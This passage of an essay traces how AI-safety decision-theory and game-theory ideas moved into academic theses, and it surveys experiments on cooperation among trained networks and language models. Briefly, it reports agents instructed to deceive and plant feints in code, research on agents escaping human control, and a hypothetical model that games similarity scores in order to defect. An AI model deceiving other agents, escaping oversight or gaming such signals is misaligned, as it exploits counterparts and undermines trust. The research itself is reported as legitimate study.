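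Halpern later had links to safety organisations. He and his Cornell colleague Bart Selman became co-principal investigators of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley (Steele, 2016, *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*). Most of CHAI's initial funding came from a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). By then Halpern and Pass had been presenting machine games for at least six years, so CHAI can't have been the source of the idea. In Steele's article, Halpern talks about using more data to estimate the probabilities of outcomes, which has little to do with counting computation against a player's utility.

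The second link is closer to his earlier work. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave him $123,682 for a project on intention that ran from 2023 to 2025. He planned to define what it means for agents to intend something, alone or together, and to design ways for them to signal their intentions. Agents could also reward or punish one another depending on how reliable those signals were. He had studied a related problem ten years earlier, when he and Pass analysed firms whose plans to sue might leak.

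Some influence ran the other way, since MIRI's 2014 agenda cited one of Halpern's books in its discussion of logical uncertainty. Halpern had little need of a safety organisation to interest him in rational choice. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Y. Halpern* credits him with bringing reasoning about knowledge into computer science and developing tools for studying awareness, causality and imperfect recall. He died in February 2026, aged 72. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) reports that he once introduced himself to economists at Princeton as a computer scientist with a PhD in mathematics who had come to talk about a subject that mainly philosophers studied.

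### A tool from MIRI in a doctoral thesis

The Australian National University is a clearer case of an idea moving from the safety community into a department. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, supervised Jan Leike's doctorate there. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike solved a problem from game theory using a tool that MIRI had published.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other during a repeated game. In 1993, they proved that Bayesian players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other really uses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's own beliefs, so the set of strategies the players consider has to include the best replies to beliefs about that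 same set.

Leike gives an example that uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section, divided by four. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever, along with the strategy that never defects first. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever. That strategy is also in the set, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit for tat, the best reply may no longer be in the set. Before Leike's work, researchers had found only small sets that contain the best reply, and in 2009 Hutter listed finding a large one as an open problem.

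Leike used the reflective oracle from the previous section, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had described in a MIRI technical report, *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. If every program involved eventually gives an output, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

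Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *a*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

- If 1 − *a* is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then *a* = 1 and the program never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *a* is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then *a* = 0 and the program always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

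The only consistent value is *a* = ½, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

Leike used a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies that includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the set. MIRI's researchers had proved only that such an oracle exists. Leike proved that a computer can approximate one ever more closely, although in general it can't compute how close the approximation is.

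A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn how their environment works. A Bayesian player who believes that some action would be disastrous may never try it and so never learn that the belief is wrong. Leike proved that players still end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they all use Thompson sampling, in which each player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true.

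The safety community clearly played a role in Leike's thesis. Leike credits the idea of reflective oracles to Taylor and Fallenstein, who built on ideas of Christiano's. He thanks MIRI for supporting his travel and making research workshops possible, and fellow students for encouraging him to read LessWrong. One of these students, Daniel Filan, later interviewed Oesterheld for his podcast. Each chapter of the thesis opens with a made-up quotation. One, attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that AIs become friendly by playing lots of Newcomb-like problems.

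But the reflective oracles appear in only one of the thesis's eight chapters, and the problem they solved came from game theory. Most of the thesis is about what AIXI and similar learners can achieve, which was already Hutter's subject. Even MIRI's part owed something to Hutter, since *Embedded Agency* used the AIXI model to explain what a theory of embedded agents lacks.

Later theses at the university took different directions. Everitt's *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) was entirely about safety. A year earlier, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) had collected the safety problems researchers had identified and surveyed the attempts to solve them. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), supervised by Hutter and Joel Veness, returned to Hutter's original subject.

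Work on reflective oracles has also continued. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which is close to what Meulemans and coauthors wanted from agents that predict themselves.

### Who stayed and who left

Leike soon moved on. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, lists his affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied risks to humanity's future, and gives a Google email address for him.

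Oesterheld also left. Conitzer, who works where computer science, economics and philosophy overlap, supervised his PhD, according to Underline's *Caspar Oesterheld*. His thesis work drew on the same mix of game theory, decision theory and theoretical computer science. He finished the degree and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile from a training programme for safety researchers. He now tries to improve how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check, and does much of this work with the AI company Anthropic. These questions closely resemble the conceptual problems he had doubted people could simply hand over to AI.

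Others have moved in several directions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* gives these careers, among others:

| Researcher | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | PhD student at Berkeley, 2017–2023 | Founder of FAR AI, a safety nonprofit |
| Michael Cohen | PhD student at Oxford | Postdoctoral researcher at CHAI |
| Andrew Critch | Research fellow at MIRI | Part-time researcher at CHAI and head of a company |
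| Karthika Mohan | Postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, 2017–2021 | Assistant professor at Oregon State University |

Critch's interests include logical uncertainty and games between programs that can read each other's code, so he brought questions from MIRI into a university. Cohen studies when an agent that plans far ahead would escape human control in order to control its own inputs, and he has designed idealised agents that would not. Mohan works on causal inference as well as AI safety, and she is the only one of the four whom the table lists in a permanent-track academic job.

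Fewer people probably leave academia than this evidence suggests, because safety organisations publish profiles of people who join them and are unlikely to feature a graduate who becomes a lecturer in game theory. Still, Leike and Oesterheld, two of the people who did most to turn safety questions into theorems during their doctorates, did not go straight into permanent academic posts.

The departments did not necessarily lose the questions. Hutter had posed the grain of truth problem years before Leike solved it, and he was still supervising theses on universal AI after Leike left. Conitzer had written about Sleeping Beauty before FOCAL existed. In both places, a professor was interested before the student arrived and could recruit others afterwards. The theses mainly gave students several years to work on questions that a professor already liked, and did less to open departments to new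 ones. A department without such a professor might well drop the subject when the student graduates.

FOCAL's newer students also suggest that the lab does more than move people between safety organisations. Emanuel Tewolde, who led the work on imperfect recall, had studied mathematics and applied machine learning to renewable energy. Ratip Emin Berker had studied physics, chemistry, mathematics and computer science. If students like these stay in academia, they may take the questions to other departments, but that is still uncertain because both were doctoral students when the Cooperative AI Foundation gave them fellowships in 2025.

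### Fellowships and the 2026 funding call

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists 16 fellows, chosen from 177 applicants. Besides Tewolde and Berker, they include Nathaniel Sauerberg, who later wrote with Oesterheld about safe Pareto improvements. Sauerberg had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a visitor at FOCAL and a MATS scholar, and was by then a PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin. His career is hard to classify as either bringing questions into universities or taking them away.

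A year later, the Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applications, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). Fellows get money for conferences and computing, and those ranked in the top 1% of applicants can also get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years. Only one of the 14, Matīss Apinis, mentions Newcomb-like problems and self-locating beliefs in his profile. He tests how large language models reason about them. Most of the others study subjects such as collusion between AI agents, negotiation and group decision-making.

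The foundation's larger funding has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of many interacting agents, with support from Google.org. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists four priorities:

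- realistic environments for testing agents
- the behaviour of large networks of agents
- the protocols agents use for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control agents in use

The Cooperative AI Foundation's full funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 paper among the earlier work it builds on. It offers grants of up to $1 million for one or two years, which can pay for PhD students. The largest grant would be less than a third of what FOCAL received at its founding.

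Theorists could apply, and work on programs that read each other's code would fit the priority on commitment. But none of the four priorities covers how an agent should reason about its copies or about someone who can predict it. A student who wants to study this may find it easier to get funding for testing deployed agents than for proving theorems about ideal ones.

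## Do the results hold for trained agents?

A theorist can choose εGroundedFairBot from all possible programs and prove that it cooperates with its copy. Developers of AI systems instead start with a neural network with random weights and adjust the weights a little at a time to raise a score, so the result depends on which small changes raised the score along the way. A sceptic can accept every theorem about program games and still doubt that the theorems are any guide to trained systems.

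Training may never reach a cooperative equilibrium, even if one exists. The folk theorems also allow so many outcomes that hardly any behaviour could contradict them. Existing theory about learning tends to support doubts that the results hold for trained agents. Bell and colleagues proved that a common kind of learner can settle only on ratifiable policies, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only ratifiable policy is to defect. Reading the opponent is also difficult, because a network that took another network's weights as input would need an input about as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

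Language models weaken this case somewhat, because they learn from human writing before they play any games. A model trained on text about tit for tat doesn't have to discover the strategy by trial and error. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that such a model may still fail to notice a cooperative equilibrium, choose a different one, or play its part badly. Researchers need experiments to find out which of these happens.

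### Networks that see how similar they are

Small-scale training experiments have mostly produced the results the sceptic would expect. In 2020, Adrian Hutter studied learners whose programs already had the structure of εGroundedFairBot, with only a few parameters left to learn. When each player just learned its best response to the other, the two still didn't reach the cooperative equilibrium.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave networks an easier task than reading the opponent's code. Each player's policy sees a single number that measures how different the two policies are, with some random noise added.

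Their simplest example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the first section. Each policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3 points. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so that player defects 20% of the time and the opponent defects 10%. The player gains 0.2 points from defecting but loses 0.3 from the opponent's defections, and ends up with 2.9.

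Two thresholds of 0.4 are also in equilibrium, with each player cooperating 40% of the time, and so are two thresholds of 0, with no cooperation. More generally, with the right measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player a higher payoff than the other could hold them down to. Oesterheld and colleagues narrow this down for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a separate amount to the payoffs. The best equilibrium in such a game gives both players the same payoff if the measure of difference meets a few reasonable conditions.

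To see whether training could find these equilibria, they built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating is hard to learn. Each action is a mathematical function, and how much a network cooperates or defects depends on how close its output is to one target function for cooperation and another for defection. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. The two networks took turns training against each other's current version.

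Networks that started from random weights generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. Cooperating with similar opponents helps only if the opponent has the same policy, and a random network doesn't. The best response to almost any opponent without that policy is to defect, so training never starts moving towards cooperation.

The researchers then pretrained each network separately to do well against both its own copy and random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the number was low and defect when it was high. When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

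The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation once they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also tried a method called LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. LOLA could also find cooperation, but less reliably. It did reach mutual cooperation in Hutter's simpler program games.

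Learning theory therefore predicted that the networks would defect. Equilibrium theory showed only that cooperation was possible, and to achieve it the designers had to know roughly what the cooperative equilibrium looked like and train the networks towards it. Random networks are also unusual opponents, and a network that can tell its copy from a random network may still cooperate with a trained opponent that defects.

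### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can write code, so they can play program games much as Tennenholtz described them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

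The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified 88% of the programs correctly when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. It was evidently following the logic and not just recognising strategies by name. Some weaker models had to reason step by step to do well, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40% to 80%. Programs that make random choices were harder for the models to classify.

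The test leaves out information that a player in a program game needs. It classifies both tit for tat and a program that always cooperates as cooperative, although only tit for tat punishes a defector.

In the next experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs and revised them over ten stages. At each stage, the two programs could read each other's code and then played ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, an agent could look at its opponent's previous one. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. Textbooks describe many strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents had to work out new ones for the coin game.

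The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their payoff, a second to do so without deception, and a third to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and only they wrote feints into their code, but they didn't earn substantially more than the agents they played. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation.

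Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also report that populations of such agents approach program equilibria. This is consistent with theory, but so is nearly any other outcome. It is also hard to tell how much the programs gained from reading each other's code, because they played ten rounds at a time and could have cooperated by responding to each other's moves, as players in any repeated game can.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

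Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, kept the models and the games the same and changed only what could make cooperation worthwhile. They compared four mechanisms:

- repetition, in which the same players continue to another round with probability 0.8
- reputation, in which players change partners every round but see what their new partner did recently
- mediation, in which players may let a third party choose for them, following a public plan that depends on who else has done so
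- contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. Cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting 1, whatever the other player did. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone.

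Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If everyone prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, that outcome can be an equilibrium under the mechanism. Repetition and reputation need a high enough chance of another round. For the strongest version of the result, reputation records must also include partners' earlier partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, grim trigger needs a continuation probability of only one half. However, unconditional defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

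The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game, a three-player game about paying for a public good, and the stag hunt, in which cooperation is already an equilibrium but players may fail to coordinate on it. The results below cover the first four games and are scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

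| Mechanism | Average with all six models equally common | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Game theory predicted the result in the first row. All the newer models defected almost every time, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes recognised that one action was better in every case but still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

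Theory also comes close to predicting the success of contracts, because a good contract makes cooperating the best choice whatever the others do. About 81% of the contracts that models proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma did this, and 94% of those for the public-goods game. The models voted on the proposals, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediation worked well because their effect on incentives is easy to see.

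Under repetition, cooperating is a good choice only if the other player will respond to it, so theory merely permits cooperation. The average for repetition is also uncertain by about 0.14, and the difference between it and the average for mediation could be due to chance.

The reputation results fit the theory least well. The models did worse when they had more information about their partners' past, although the stronger theorem relies on that information. They cooperated more when another round was less likely, which should have given them less reason to cooperate. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde notes that the models had no way to agree on a social norm for interpreting the records, and that a different version of the mechanism might do better.

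The last column comes from a simulation in which users switched to models with higher payoffs. Each model began with an equal share of the population, and the shares changed over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared and the average payoff fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, cooperation became almost universal. Some models' rankings changed greatly during the simulation. In the public-goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3-30B fell from second-best to second-worst.

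This partly answers the sceptic, who would expect cooperation to collapse under pressure to earn more. But the simulation changed only how common each model was, not the models' weights, and further training could produce behaviour that none of the six showed. The starting population also matters, because a population of unconditional defectors would be in equilibrium, with no better strategy present for selection to favour.

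### Which decision theory do language models favour?

A model that defects against a stranger might still cooperate with its copy, depending on how it reasons about cases like Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and several coauthors created a dataset of questions to study this reasoning. Some questions test ability, for example by asking what causal or evidential decision theory recommends in a given case. Others cover points on which supporters of the two theories disagree, and so show which theory the model leans toward.

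The more capable models leaned more towards evidential decision theory (EDT). According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), the dataset's creators discovered this trend, and Anthropic found it again when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that evaluation, gives reasons for caution. Anthropic's Mythos model got nearly all the ability questions right but was far from always giving EDT's answer to the attitude questions. Opus 4.7 says it does not endorse EDT when asked directly. The commentary suggests that the models may instead be moving towards functional decision theory (FDT), which the dataset wasn't designed to detect.

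FDT and ordinary EDT disagree in a case called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if she predicts that you will pay her once you are there. FDT recommends paying when you arrive. Ordinary EDT recommends keeping your money, because you are already safe by then, so a driver who can predict this leaves you in the desert.

Cases like this are rare in the dataset. EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost every question, so the trend fits both theories about equally well. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. There were 17, leaving aside questions that mixed in other issues. Cooper thinks FDT and EDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a leaning towards FDT can't explain the disagreement on those. Only two of the 17 resembled the hitchhiker case.

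One of the 13 resembled the case from the first section in which a gene causes both a disease and a fondness for a harmless habit. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up the habit. Most defenders of EDT reject this answer, arguing that noticing your fondness for the habit already gives you the bad news.

The questions that Cooper left aside show how hard it is to measure whether a model leans toward causal or evidential decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the causal answer but might only reflect a view about when assistants should give warnings.

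Neither decision theory predicted the trend, since both are about how an agent ought to choose, not what a model will learn from training. The trend also isn't much evidence that EDT is right. Better models may reason better about these cases, but they may also have learned from different texts or had different training afterwards.

### Cooperating because of a number

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on this kind of reasoning. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and asked it to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers from each of nine models at every level.

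Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and its reasoning tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but fell back to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

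The turning point for the six roughly matches a simple calculation. With the payoffs from CoopEval, suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is above one half. If the other player instead does the opposite of what you do the rest of the time, as the near-copy in the first section did, the threshold rises to three quarters. Both assumptions appeared in the models' written reasoning, though the first was more common.

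Kundu and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a new equilibrium concept. A strategy that everyone uses is in equilibrium if no player would gain by switching when each other player would make the same switch with probability *b*. If *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If *b* is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose the strategy that is best when everyone uses it. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation is the only such equilibrium when *b* is above one half.

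The researchers developed the concept after seeing how the models behaved, so its fit with the results above is not a successful prediction. It fits other results less well. The threshold for the three-player public-goods game is also one half, but the models had much more trouble cooperating in that game. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Three models cooperated to some extent even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

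The models failed most clearly when the researchers told them where the score came from. The supposed sources included tests of moral judgment, personality and expert knowledge, the Newcomb-like questions, and sequences of coin tosses and die rolls, but the source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores came from coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such scores were meaningless, but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

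Even EDT doesn't support this, since matching coin tosses are no evidence about what the other player will choose. The models seem to have learned that high similarity goes with cooperation without learning why.

The researchers then calculated real similarity scores and let the models play. When they measured how often two models gave the same answers to a very hard exam, the scores were low and the models almost always defected, achieving less than 2% of the possible gain from moving from mutual defection to full cooperation. When the models read each other's answers and explanations on the same exam and judged the similarity themselves, the scores were high and the models achieved 62% of that gain. Neither method reveals much about how the other model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, since two models can get different exam questions wrong and still make the same choice in a game.

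These scores also lack the feature that made cooperation stable for Oesterheld and colleagues' networks. When one of those networks became more prone to defect, it also became less similar to its opponent, which could detect the change and respond. A score from an old exam stays the same however a model plays. A designer could therefore submit a model that answers the exam like everyone else's but always defects, earning 3 points against each opponent that cooperates because the score is high. GPT-5.4 mini came close to this without anyone intending it. It defected at every level of similarity, and most of its scores with the other models were high.
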